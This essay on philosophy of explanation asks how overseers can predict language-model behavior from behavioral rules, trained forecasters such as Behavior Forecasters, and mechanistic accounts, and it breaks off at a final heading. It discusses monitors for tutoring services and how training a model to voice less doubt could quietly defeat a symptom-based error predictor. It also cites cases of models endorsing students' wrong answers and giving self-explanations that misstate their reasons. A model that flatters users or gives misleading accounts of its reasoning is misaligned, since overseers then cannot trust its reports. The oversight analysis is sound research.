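A narrower rule can guide action better than a broader one. Blanchard and colleagues imagine a treatment that usually cures patients with variant A of a gene. It cures some patients with variant B and harms others, and nobody can describe in manageable terms which patients it will harm. The rule "The treatment causes recovery" covers everyone it cures. The rule "Among patients with variant A, the treatment causes recovery" leaves out the variant B patients who would have benefited, but a doctor who follows it will not harm the other variant B patients. Which rule is more useful depends on whether the doctor cares more about the missed cures or the harm.

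An overseer can face the same choice. Let rule C be "with the tutoring prompt, the model endorses a tentative wrong answer 10 percent of the time and a plain one 20 percent of the time". C holds in only two pairs in the invented table, while B holds in those two and four more, so B is broader. Suppose the overseer will require a monitor for a tutoring service if the model endorses more than 40 percent of insistent students' mistakes. Using rule B, she predicts 30 percent and doesn't require the monitor, but the true rate is 55 percent. Rule C doesn't cover insistent students, so if she uses it she has to test the model, and she learns from the test that the service needs a monitor.

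Rule C's drawback is that it would also have her test four pairs that B gets right. She should prefer C when a test takes little effort compared with the harm from a wrong decision, as is often true with a model she can query. If she cannot test at all, perhaps because the product does not exist yet, a broad rule with unknown limits may be the best she has.

The restrictions in C are also not equally useful. The one that excludes insistent users is needed because the prediction fails for them, but the one that limits the rule to the tutoring prompt is unnecessary, since the same figures hold in two other backgrounds. Someone who reads only the rule cannot tell whether a restriction is there because the prediction failed outside it or because no one tested outside it. Karvonen and colleagues train a model to write reports about its own behavior, and these reports record some of this information.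 Their template includes the behavior's rate, each supported cause with the edits that changed the rate, and each refuted hypothesis with the edits that did not. It has no separate entry for the conditions under which a supported cause stops mattering, which is the information needed for guidance.

### Why counting conditions does not rank rules

Rules A and B have no pair in common at a tolerance of 10 points. Neither is broader than the other under Blanchard and colleagues' definition. They concede in a note that such comparisons may be impossible without some measure of how many circumstances there are and how much each matters.

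Which rule holds in more pairs depends on what the overseer counts as one background. With her current backgrounds, rule B holds in six pairs and rule A in four. Suppose she splits "second AI agent present" into three, according to which company made the agent, and the rates are the same for all three. Rule A now holds in ten pairs and rule B still holds in six, although neither the model nor the rules have changed.

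One could measure how wide a range is instead of counting its members, since cutting an interval into pieces does not make it wider. Azhar and Loeb (2020), in *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth*, develop such a measure for physical models with adjustable parameters. They consider an explanation deeper if a wider range of parameter values would have produced the same or nearly the same outcome. By this measure, cosmic inflation, an early period of very rapid expansion, explains the flatness of space today more deeply than the big bang model of the 1970s, which did not include inflation.

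Borrowing this measure raises two problems. First, it needs an overall range of possible values to compare against, and Azhar and Loeb admit that choosing a reasonable range is partly subjective when the theory doesn't supply one. Overseers could perhaps agree on a range for sampling temperature, but there is not even a natural unit for measuring a range of system prompts. Second, the measure favors outcomes that stay the same, whereas depth in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense favors rules that remain correct as the outcome changes. If a model endorsed half of all wrong answers whatever the user's manner, that rate would be very robust, but a rule about manner would have nothing to explain.

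### Ranking rules by their use

If neither counting nor measuring determines the ranking, it may have to depend on what someone wants the rule for. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, formalize this idea by judging an explanation by how much it improves the listener's decisions. Its value is the reward the listener can expect from acting after hearing it, minus the reward they could have expected without it.

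In their example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob, who lives nearby under a thatched roof, asks why. The fire required both the thatch and the drought. The answers "because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" would each rule out one of the four causal structures he considers possible, so they are equally informative. But he is deciding whether to replace his roof, and only the answer about thatch helps him do that.

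Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener will have to decide. Harding and colleagues propose a stand-in for these cases, called the manipulation game. The listener picks one factor to change, and he scores in each possible circumstance where changing it would change the outcome, with each circumstance weighted by its probability.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 percent of houses have thatch, there is a drought 60 percent of the time, and the two are independent. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference only during a drought, so the roof scores 0.6, and changing the weather makes a difference only to thatched houses, so the weather scores 0.1. If either factor is enough for a fire, the roof scores 0.4 and the weather 0.9. A helpful speaker therefore cites the rarer factor when both are necessary and the more common one when either is enough. Harding and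 colleagues note that people follow this pattern when they choose which cause to mention.

The game scores factors rather than rules, but an overseer who wants to compare rules can still use its weights. She adds up the probabilities of the pairs in a rule's range, for the use she has in mind, instead of counting the pairs. Suppose a second agent takes part in 10 percent of conversations, the other three backgrounds are equally common, and users are tentative, plain and insistent equally often. Then rule B holds in 60 percent of cases and rule A in 20 percent. If a second agent takes part in 90 percent of conversations, A holds in about 91 percent and B in about 7 percent. Splitting a background into smaller ones no longer changes the result, because their probabilities add up to that of the original.

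These weights are a problem for oversight, where a rare case may matter most, because rare cases count for little in the manipulation game. The general formula can do better, since its rewards can make one rare mistake count for more than many common ones, but someone has to supply those rewards.

Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, describe another way in which the quality of an explanation depends on its audience. Their definition is inspired by counterfactual explanations, but they argue that it must also account for what the listener already believes about each fact the explanation might offer. An overseer who assumes that insistent users usually get their way would learn little from rule A's figure of 70 percent, while someone who assumes that a model ignores tone would learn a great deal.

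An explanation can be informative even when it states a cause the listener already knows. In another of Harding and colleagues' examples, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before. He knows that his lateness has annoyed Charlie and wonders whether the forgotten birthday has too. A friend tells him that Charlie is annoyed "because you were late". Bob can infer that the birthday is not part of the problem, because the friend would otherwise have mentioned it. An overseer who reads a list of causes may likewise infer that anything the list omits is not a cause, and she may be wrong if the investigator never tested it.

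A rule's range isn't a matter of opinion, even when the ranking is tied to use. Woodward separates invariance from resiliency, the philosopher Brian Skyrms's term for how firmly a belief withstands changes in a person's other beliefs. Most people are very sure that no humans live on other planets, but a colony on Mars would make that false. Likewise, once an overseer has fixed a tolerance, which pairs belong to V depends on the model and not on her confidence in the rule. Her purposes and beliefs affect only how much each pair matters to her. Harding and colleagues accept that a listener with odd beliefs or aims may be best served by an explanation without the usual virtues.

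### From one model to another

So far each rule has concerned a single model. Developers replace models often, and an overseer would like to carry her rules over to the next model.

Woodward would treat how widely a rule holds as a separate question from whether it explains. In his view, whether a rule explains depends only on what would happen to the same object under an intervention, not on what happens in other objects. Under Mendel's law of segregation, each of the two copies of a gene ends up in half of an organism's eggs or sperm. Some genes violate this law, and it holds as widely as it does only because natural selection favored it. The law can still explain changes in gene frequency in a population that follows it.

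Holding in other systems does not make a rule more explanatory either. Hitchcock and Woodward compare a neural circuit found in both snails and humans with one found in a single species of snail. Rules about the widespread circuit have greater scope, meaning they apply to more systems, but they may hold under exactly the same interventions as rules about the rare one. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* also treats scope of generalization separately, as one of four axes for classifying explanations in research on these models. For an overseer who has to forecast how a new model will behave, though, scope matters most. She can add the model to the definition, so that the range consists of triples (x, b, m), but she then needs a reason to expect triples with a new m to fall in that range.

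Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what reason there could be to expect a finding about one model's internal parts to carry over to another model. He defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and notes that nobody knows what a representative sample of instances would look like. He proposes five axes along which a finding might generalize. These axes concern internals, so applying them to behavioral rules extends his proposal, and only two have a clear behavioral counterpart.

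| Axis | What two models share | Counterpart for a behavioral rule |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Parts that do the same job | The same change to the input changes behavior in the same way |
| Developmental | Parts that emerge at a similar point in training | The behavior appears after a similar amount of training |
| Positional | Parts in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth | None |
| Relational | Parts that interact with other parts in the same way | At most, the same rules tend to hold together |
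| Configurational | Parts that occupy the same region in the space of possible weights | None |

Trott tested part of the scheme on attention heads, components that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. He looked for heads that attend mainly to the token just before the current one, using Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size was trained from nine random starting points on the same data, and he examined the models at 16 stages of training. In all four sizes, such heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. They emerged earlier and more sharply in the larger models. Their location in the network was much less consistent, even between models that differed only in their random start.

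Agreement on one axis is therefore weak evidence of agreement on another, even for these models, which were about as similar as separately trained models can be. A successor to a commercial model may differ from it in architecture, size and data at once. An overseer with black-box access can check the functional axis by repeating her prompt edits on the new model, but she can check the developmental axis only if the developer lets her query copies saved during training.

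## The view that accurate prediction is enough

On the predictive view, an overseer could want nothing more from a rule than accurate forecasts of what a model will do.

One practical advantage of this view is that anyone can score a forecast. The Brier score, for example, is the average of (p − y)² over all cases, where p is the forecast probability of the behavior and y is 1 if the behavior occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Two overseers who disagree about what an explanation is can still find out whose forecasts are better. Explanations are harder to score because, as Mayne, Kang and colleagues point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), nobody can in practice observe the true explanation and compare it with the one offered.

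### Hempel's symmetry thesis

The view descends from the covering-law model, set out by Hempel and Paul Oppenheim in 1948, which treats explanation as deduction from laws. For example, copper expands when heated, and this rod is copper and was heated, so it expanded. Someone who has already measured the rod can use this argument to explain why it expanded, and someone who hasn't can use it to predict that the measurement will show expansion. Explanation and prediction then have the same logical form and differ only in what the person knows beforehand. According to this symmetry thesis, every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and every prediction of this form could serve as an explanation.

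Critics found counterexamples in both directions. A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. Michael Scriven's example of paresis, a late complication of syphilis, seems to be an explanation that could not have been a prediction. Only people with untreated syphilis get paresis, so the syphilis explains why a patient has it. But most untreated patients never get it, so a doctor would have predicted that this patient would not. Hempel continued to hold that every explanation is a potential prediction, but he came to doubt that every prediction is a potential explanation. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) says that the covering-law model soon proved inadequate and that no universally accepted theory has replaced it.

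The paresis example is less of a problem for behavioral rules than for medicine, because an overseer can submit the same prompt a thousand times. If a rule implies that some phrase raises the rate of a behavior from 0 to 5 percent, she can check that prediction even though the behavior remains unlikely in any one response. The barometer example is a more serious problem, because predicting a rate accurately does not show what the rate depends on.

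Philosophers of explanation had largely ignored prediction for some forty years when Douglas argued in 2009 that this neglect had weakened their theories. She proposed that explanations help people generate new predictions. This leaves room for predictions that explain nothing, so it does not revive the symmetry thesis. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009) defends a related position against Joshua Epstein, who had argued that predictive capacity should play only a minor role in judging an explanation. The claim that good explanations predict does not imply that whatever predicts well explains, which is what the strong form of the predictive view requires.

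### Scoring an explanation by the predictions it supports

Researchers have measured explanations of language models by counterfactual simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model does on altered versions of an input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A person who trusts this explanation will expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If the model says they cannot, the explanation has misled her about the model, even though the answer is correct.

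Chen and colleagues score explanations in two ways. Precision is the share of altered questions on which the person's inference matches the model's answer, counting only questions for which the explanation implies an answer. Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between those questions, so an explanation that bears on more varied questions scores higher. The two scores were almost uncorrelated in the experiments, so an explanation can do well on one and badly on the other.

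In one case, GPT-4's answer was that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, do not commonly eat pork. Its later answer was that pork belly is not hard to find there. Precision on general-knowledge questions of this kind averaged about 80 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations. An overseer therefore cannot identify the explanations that predict well by how convincing they sound.

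Precision alone does not show that the explanation helped, because a person might have guessed 80 percent of the answers without it. Later studies therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built around this comparison, with yes-or-no questions about invented scenarios on 12 topics, such as hiring and moral dilemmas. Each scenario has five blanks, each with 15 possible phrases. GPT-4 received ten of a model's past answers, with or without explanations, and predicted the probability that the model would answer yes to a new question.

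Mills and colleagues included phrases in the new questions that never appeared in the examples, because a predictor can do well on familiar cases by interpolating between known answers, without any grasp of the model's reasoning. The questions also have no objectively correct answers. If they had been calculus problems that the model usually solved, a calculus lesson would have helped to predict its answers without revealing anything about the model.

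None of the four kinds of explanation helped on average. Mills and colleagues measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect forecast. For the two models they studied, the errors were 0.10 and 0.08 without explanations, and 0.09 to 0.10 and 0.08 to 0.10 with them. GPT-4 could use a good explanation. For an artificial model that followed a simple formula, a rough description of it cut the error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. So the explanations were probably the problem, although both models studied were small and are now old.

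### Do models' own explanations help?

Newer models do better. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 of them, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most asked for a prediction about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and the two versions of a question differed in at most two details. Five other models predicted the answer to the altered question, first without the original answer's explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

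gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, the gain is 10/30, or 33 percent. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent.

But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. An overseer who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

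Most of the gain also does not depend on a model reporting on itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer, and the substitutes produced 88 to 95 percent as much gain as the originals. The models' own explanations were consistently better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of gain, which they take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. An advocate of the predictive view can accept these results, since on that view an explanation is good if it predicts, whoever wrote it.

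Random variation complicates these scores. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should not treat a single run of a self-explanation test as definitive, because a model's answers and explanations can both change between runs. Mayne and colleagues used one answer per question, but for two models they estimated how well a predictor would do if it always knew the most likely answer. For Gemma-3-27B, that predictor's gain would have been 91 percent, while the actual gain was 35 percent, so randomness accounts for only a small part of the shortfall.

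People may benefit less than these figures suggest. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model acting as judge by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The 28 human participants improved only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, and with 700 predictions in each condition, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The participants' average confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. For an overseer, this combination is worse than no explanation, because she would check fewer of her predictions without making better ones.

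The results also depended on how Hong and Roth altered the questions. Human accuracy rose by 6 points when they added background facts and fell by 2 points when they had GPT-3.5 rewrite the questions. A simulatability score therefore depends on the test questions as well as the explanation, much as a rule's range of validity depends on which backgrounds an overseer counts.

Researchers can also ask a model to predict the effect of an edit directly. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to make small changes to a text that would reverse their own classification of it. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When told to name the key evidence first, a model made edits that more closely matched the evidence people had marked, but these edits were no more reliable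 at reversing its answers and were often less so. As with plausibility, agreement with human judgment was a poor guide to whether the model's predictions about itself were correct.

### Predictors that offer no explanation

If accurate prediction is all that matters, an overseer can do without explanations and train a program to make the forecasts. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, do this for the question of whether an answer is correct. After the model answers, they ask it about 50 further questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are your responses free from bias?", and record the probability z that it says yes to each. A simple formula combines these numbers:

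P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β₅₀z₅₀)))

The weights β come from training on answers already marked right or wrong. For some tasks, the formula also includes the probabilities of the possible answers. The method needs only black-box access, since repeated sampling can estimate each z.

Sam and colleagues measure success by the chance that the formula ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 0.73 on school mathematics and 0.79 on programming problems. The formula also worked on new questions and models. It scored 0.79 to 0.90 on one set of factual questions using weights learned from another, and 0.83 to 0.84 on a Llama model using weights learned from the next size down. Neither result relied on marked answers from the new question set or model. Sam and colleagues say they treat the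 responses as abstract inputs and not as explanations.

Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, propose a more ambitious replacement for explanations. They study reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can leave out things that affected the answer, so an overseer who trusts it may make bad forecasts. Levy and colleagues instead train a second model, called a Behavior Forecaster, to take one run (the prompt, reasoning and answer) and output a number describing what the first model would do in other runs.

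They train it for two targets. One is rerun consistency, the probability that another run on the same prompt gives the same answer. To label the runs, they run the model ten times on each prompt. A run's label is (c − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of usable runs and c is the number that gave the same answer, counting the run itself. If 8 of 10 usable runs give an answer, each of those 8 gets 7/9, or about 0.78.

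Counterfactual sensitivity is how much the answer depends on one part of the prompt, such as a single statement in a logic puzzle. Levy and colleagues delete that part and run the model ten more times. If the answer's frequency was f before the deletion and f′ after it, the label is (f − f′)/f, or 0 if the answer became more common. A fall from 9 runs in 10 to 3 in 10 gives 0.67. They use only prompts on which at least 70 percent of the original runs agree, so that they don't mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the deletion.

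For comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the same numbers from the same runs. The scores below are rank correlations for runs of Qwen3.5-2B, where 1 means the forecasts put all the cases in the right order and 0 means no relation.

| Predictor | Counterfactual sensitivity | Rerun consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior Forecaster | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

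The Forecasters also used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation, but they had trained on thousands of labeled runs, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had no training on the task. The comparison shows that training reveals patterns a capable reader misses, but not that forecasting without explanations beats forecasting with good ones.

An outside tester could not build the best version of the Forecaster, because Levy and colleagues start each one from a copy of the model whose behavior it predicts, which requires that model's weights. In their tests on another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, starting the Forecaster from random weights lowered the correlation from 0.72 to 0.53 for counterfactual sensitivity and from 0.57 to 0.48 for rerun consistency.

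### Symptoms and edits

The barometer objection applies to some of these predictors but not others, depending on whether their training data include the results of changing the factor in question.

In the earlier example, hurried programmers indent carelessly and choose misleading names, but only the names cause errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of scripts have misleading names. Careless indentation occurs in 90 percent of those scripts and in 10 percent of the rest. The model makes errors on 80 percent of scripts with misleading names and on 5 percent of the others. A predictor that uses only the indentation will learn to forecast a 65 percent chance of error for careless scripts and an 8 percent chance for tidy ones. On new scripts from the same programmers, its Brier score is 0.13. Always forecasting the overall error rate of 27.5 percent would give a worse score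 of 0.20, so the predictor is useful.

Suppose the overseer runs a program that tidies the indentation of every script. The predictor then forecasts an 8 percent chance of error for each one, but the error rate is still 27.5 percent, and the score worsens to 0.24. If she had trained the predictor on scripts whose indentation she had set at random, it would have learned that indentation makes no difference. In the earlier notation, a predictor learns P(Y | X = x) from ordinary cases and P(Y | do(X = x)) from edited ones.

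Sam and colleagues' formula tracks a symptom. The model answers the follow-up questions after it has given its main answer, so changing those replies could not make the main answer more correct. Instructing the model to say yes to every question about its own work would change only the replies, just as nailing down a barometer's dial changes the reading and not the weather. The formula also works well on new datasets and larger models, but a symptom can be reliable in many settings.

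Levy and colleagues' labels for counterfactual sensitivity, by contrast, come from editing prompts. A Forecaster that predicts them well has learned something about which parts of a prompt the answer depends on. Karvonen and colleagues likewise train models on the outcomes of prompt edits. For these targets, the predictive and interventionist views largely agree, because a predictor scores well only if it is right about what would happen if the prompt were changed.

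Even then, the Forecaster may have learned more about the tasks than about the model. Levy and colleagues write that removing the reasoning from its input substantially hurts its predictions of both targets. Their figures show this for rerun consistency, where the correlation falls from 0.57 to 0.32. But for counterfactual sensitivity, it falls only from 0.723 to 0.714 when the prompt and answer remain. A logic puzzle largely determines which statements matter to its answer, so a predictor could learn to recognize them without learning anything specific to the model. Mills and colleagues chose questions without correct answers to avoid this.

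### What the need for retraining shows

An exact copy of a language model, run on each new prompt, would come close to predicting the effect of every possible edit, and it would predict more accurately than any rule. As Mills and colleagues note, copying the weights allows perfect simulation with minimal comprehension. If accurate prediction were enough, the copy would be the best possible explanation of the model, and an overseer who can query the model would have nothing left to explain, even though she would still not know which of the countless possible prompts to run.

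An advocate of the predictive view can reply that people must be able to make the predictions themselves. Chen and colleagues build this into their measure by asking what a human would infer. This sensible amendment brings the view close to Douglas's, but an advocate who adopts it concedes that accuracy isn't all that matters. The rule about parameter names is much less accurate than a copy of Gemma, but a programmer can use it to say what will probably happen with a function nobody has tested.

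The results on new data show how much this matters for trained predictors. Levy and colleagues trained Forecasters for OLMo-3-7B-Think on two of three datasets and tested them on the third, then trained them further on labeled cases from the third and tested them again. The figures are rank correlations.

| New dataset | Sensitivity, before | Sensitivity, after | Consistency, before | Consistency, after |
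|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS (factual claims) | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| RuleTaker (logic puzzles) | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| TreeCut (mathematics problems) | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Before the extra training, the forecasts of rerun consistency on logic puzzles were no better than guesses. The extra training took little computation, at most about 600 steps, but the labels for rerun consistency alone required running the model ten times on each of 1,275 prompts from the new dataset. However, without further training, the forecasters still beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on a held-out part of FEVEROUS that dealt with numbers.

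A predictor's need for retraining is evidence about stability, that is, whether what it learned still holds when the background changes. It does not settle whether the predictor learned what the behavior depends on, because explanatory rules can also fail in new settings. The forecasts based on edits did carry over better than the forecasts of consistency, as one might expect if edits teach a predictor about dependence. But the two targets differ in other ways, and Sam and colleagues' formula carried over well although it tracks a symptom. Levy and colleagues say that a stronger test would need training on a much wider range of tasks.

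The limitation is still serious for oversight. Retraining a Forecaster for a new setting requires running the model there thousands of times, which already gives the overseer much of the information she wanted to forecast. A rule in words can also fail in a new setting, but she can see what it assumes. If a firm writes its code in a language without named parameters, she knows that the rule about names will not help. A Forecaster still outputs a number for that code, with no sign that the number is unreliable.

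How much this matters depends on how she will use the forecast. If she wants to send doubtful answers to a human reviewer, a symptom is enough, and Sam and colleagues' formula may serve her better than any explanation now available. But the formula doesn't show her what to change if she wants fewer wrong answers. Acting on the symptom could even make the formula useless. If a developer trained the model to express less doubt in its follow-up replies, the formula would forecast fewer errors, but the model would make as many as before.

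## The view that a rule needs a mechanism behind it

Anyone who knew how a model produces its follow-up replies could have predicted that training it to express less doubt would make Sam and colleagues' formula useless. Mechanists conclude from cases like this that a behavioral rule itself needs explaining, and that we can tell when it will fail only if we know what produces the behavior.

### Effects in psychology

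The first half of the argument has a precedent in psychology. Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, points out that psychologists usually call their well-confirmed regularities "effects". In the McGurk effect, people who hear one syllable while watching a speaker's lips form another often report hearing a third. Cummins argues that the effect doesn't explain why a particular listener misheard, because it is just the fact that people mishear this way. He likewise treats the law of effect, according to which animals tend to repeat actions that have brought rewards, as something psychologists discovered and then had to explain.

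By this reasoning, the investigators who found that Gemma misstates the range of `randomNum` when the parameter names suggest limits have discovered an effect of parameter names but still have to explain it.

Explaining a rule about a model's behavior might not require looking inside the model. Cummins favors functional analysis, which explains a complex capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones. *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2020) argues that such analyses can meet the usual standards for good explanations without being mechanistic. For example, to state the range of `randomNum`, Gemma has to find the smallest value, find the largest and report both. Its answer of 2 to 9 for `randomNum(10, 2)` has the right smallest value and the wrong largest one, so the error is in finding or reporting the largest. This analysis adds detail that the rule about names lacks,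 and it uses only Gemma's responses.

### What a mechanism adds

Mechanists also want an explanation to identify the parts of the system. According to Millière and Buckner (2024) in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, a mechanistic explanation identifies these parts, how they affect one another and how their organization produces the behavior. They contrast it with a model that only redescribes the behavior and with an explanation that treats the behavior as an instance of a general law.

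Looking inside a model is not enough to explain its behavior. Millière and Buckner think that writing out an entire language model as one enormous mathematical function would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. They have the same complaint about describing a model's achievements as mere next-word prediction.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a stricter definition. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain neural networks by their internal workings, and they count an explanation as part of it only if it meets four conditions. The rule about parameter names clearly meets just one.

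| Condition | What it requires | The rule about parameter names |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | The explanation concerns the network itself, which outputs a probability for each possible next token, and not the software around it | Fails, since the error rate also depends on how the software samples tokens |
| Ontic | It refers to real entities and not to convenient fictions | Unclear, since the names are real but belong to the prompt |
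| Causal-mechanistic | It follows the process from input to output without unexplained gaps | Fails |
| Falsifiable | Evidence could show that it is wrong | Passes, since renaming might have made no difference |

They also distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a model. It is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's. Suppose a model has memorized the multiplication table up to 12 × 12, and someone explains its answers as repeated addition. The explanation gives the right output for every product in the table, but it wrongly implies that the model can also work out 13 × 17.

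Millière and Buckner describe a real case of this kind. In 2023, Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on tests of recognizing another person's false belief. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the test stories, and performance fell significantly. A child who passes the original tests will probably pass the altered ones too, because children seem to use a general ability to understand other minds. GPT-3 may instead have relied on patterns in its training text, which includes many discussions of these tests.

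The case shows that a rule can fail unexpectedly when nobody knows the mechanism behind it. But Ullman found the weakness by editing prompts, so the case doesn't show that only knowledge of the mechanism could have exposed it.

### The gearbox

The essay *Gears vs Behavior* makes the second half of the mechanist's argument with an imaginary box with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Hundreds of teams fit statistical models to a huge record of how the wheel turns when someone turns the crank, and the best model is extremely accurate. But it contains no information about what is in the box, because three gears and five gears could produce exactly the same record.

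Then someone attaches a motor that turns the crank faster than a person could, or throws a switch that nobody has touched before and disconnects the gears. The statistical model can't reliably predict what happens in either case, while a person who has seen the gears knows what to expect. The motor takes the cited factor, the crank's speed, outside the tested range, and the switch changes a background condition.

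The essay's real-world example is the Phillips curve. Almost a century of economic data showed low unemployment when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could keep unemployment low by keeping inflation high. But in the 1970s both were high for several years, because people had come to expect inflation and acted accordingly. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted that this pattern would break down, using simple models of what individuals would expect and do.

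Still, the essay concedes that a model without gears can predict very well when data are plentiful and nothing changes. It also accepts that observing the box from outside reveals something about what is inside. For example, if the wheel's motion depends only on how the crank is turning now, not on how it turned a moment ago, the box probably doesn't contain a flywheel.

The essay goes too far in treating high speeds as no problem for someone who knows the gears. That person also relies on rules, such as that gears are rigid and their teeth stay engaged, and these rules also hold only within limits. A motor might strip the teeth at some speed, and a drawing of the gears wouldn't show what that speed is. Knowing a mechanism is still useful because it usually lets people predict a system under more conditions. But an overseer can also find a rule's limits by testing beyond them, just as anyone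 could learn what the switch does by flipping it.

### Finding the behavior first

Another objection, from *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023), is that researchers need a good description of what models do before they can look for mechanisms, because otherwise they don't know what they are trying to explain.

Their main example is copying. Researchers noticed that Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can reproduce phrases from earlier in a text. This helped others find the attention heads that do the copying, and then induction heads, which continue more abstract patterns. Induction heads appear to let a model pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Research that started from a model's internals has sometimes gone less well. Several groups noticed that the vectors models use to represent words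 point in a narrow range of directions, took this for a defect and tried to correct it. Later work suggests that the narrow range may be harmless or even useful.

Holtzman and colleagues define a behavior as a rule that predicts some aspect of a model's output from its input. They measure how much it explains by mutual information:

I = H(output) − H(output | the rule's prediction)

where H is uncertainty in bits. For a simplified version, let the output be only whether a response contains the `randomNum` error, and suppose that half the prompts use `max` and `min` and half use `a` and `b`. The overall error rate is then 45 percent, which leaves 0.99 bits of uncertainty about each response. Someone who knows the rule and sees which names a prompt uses has only 0.39 bits left, so the rule supplies about 0.6 bits. This measure belongs with the predictive view, and a barometer would score well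 on it too. Holtzman and colleagues do add that a good behavior should point to regularities that suggest new hypotheses.

They also imagine that a laboratory releases the "Newformer", a model that outperforms every Transformer and has a completely different design. It has no attention heads, so methods for studying them would be useless, but researchers could still check whether it copies, repeats itself or handles misspelled words poorly. Something similar happened on a smaller scale when Transformers replaced an earlier kind of network before anyone had a full theory of how the earlier kind worked.

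A mechanist can accept that description comes first, since people must notice an effect before they can explain it. The Newformer is a harder problem for the claim that overseers need to understand mechanisms, because an overseer who works to understand one model's internals may have to start again with its successor. She can at least use her list of behavioral rules to decide what to test in the new model.

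### Explaining without the parts

Interventionists hold that a rule can explain something even if the rule itself still needs explaining. Heating the gas in a balloon explains why the balloon expanded, even to someone who has never heard of molecules, because the balloon would have stayed the same size if nobody had heated the gas.

Cummins's argument looks less damaging once we separate the question of why something happened in a particular case from the question of why the rule holds. A psychologist can explain that a listener heard the wrong syllable because the lips the listener was watching formed a different one, and that the listener would have heard correctly if they had matched. But the McGurk effect doesn't explain why lips influence hearing at all. Similarly, the parameter names explain why Gemma misstated the range of `randomNum`, but the rule about names doesn't explain why names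 affect Gemma this way.

If a rule could not explain anything because it needed explaining itself, the same would be true of most mechanisms, and only the most basic physics would explain anything. Gears explain how a wheel turns, even though the rigidity of their metal and the forces between its atoms also need explaining.

The two views are also closer than they seem. Millière and Buckner use Woodward's account to define what it means for one part of a network to affect another. On that definition, a mechanism is a set of interventionist rules about parts, and the two views disagree largely about which variables a rule should include.

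The best variables for an overseer are sometimes outside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explaining a network may not help much to explain the larger system that uses it, which may call other programs, combine several attempts at an answer or include several agents. They compare a group of agents to a flock of birds, whose movements are hard to understand by studying one bird. They also think the right amount of detail depends on the purpose, so a rough account may be enough for steering a model but not for guaranteeing that it is safe.

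### Training as another kind of backing

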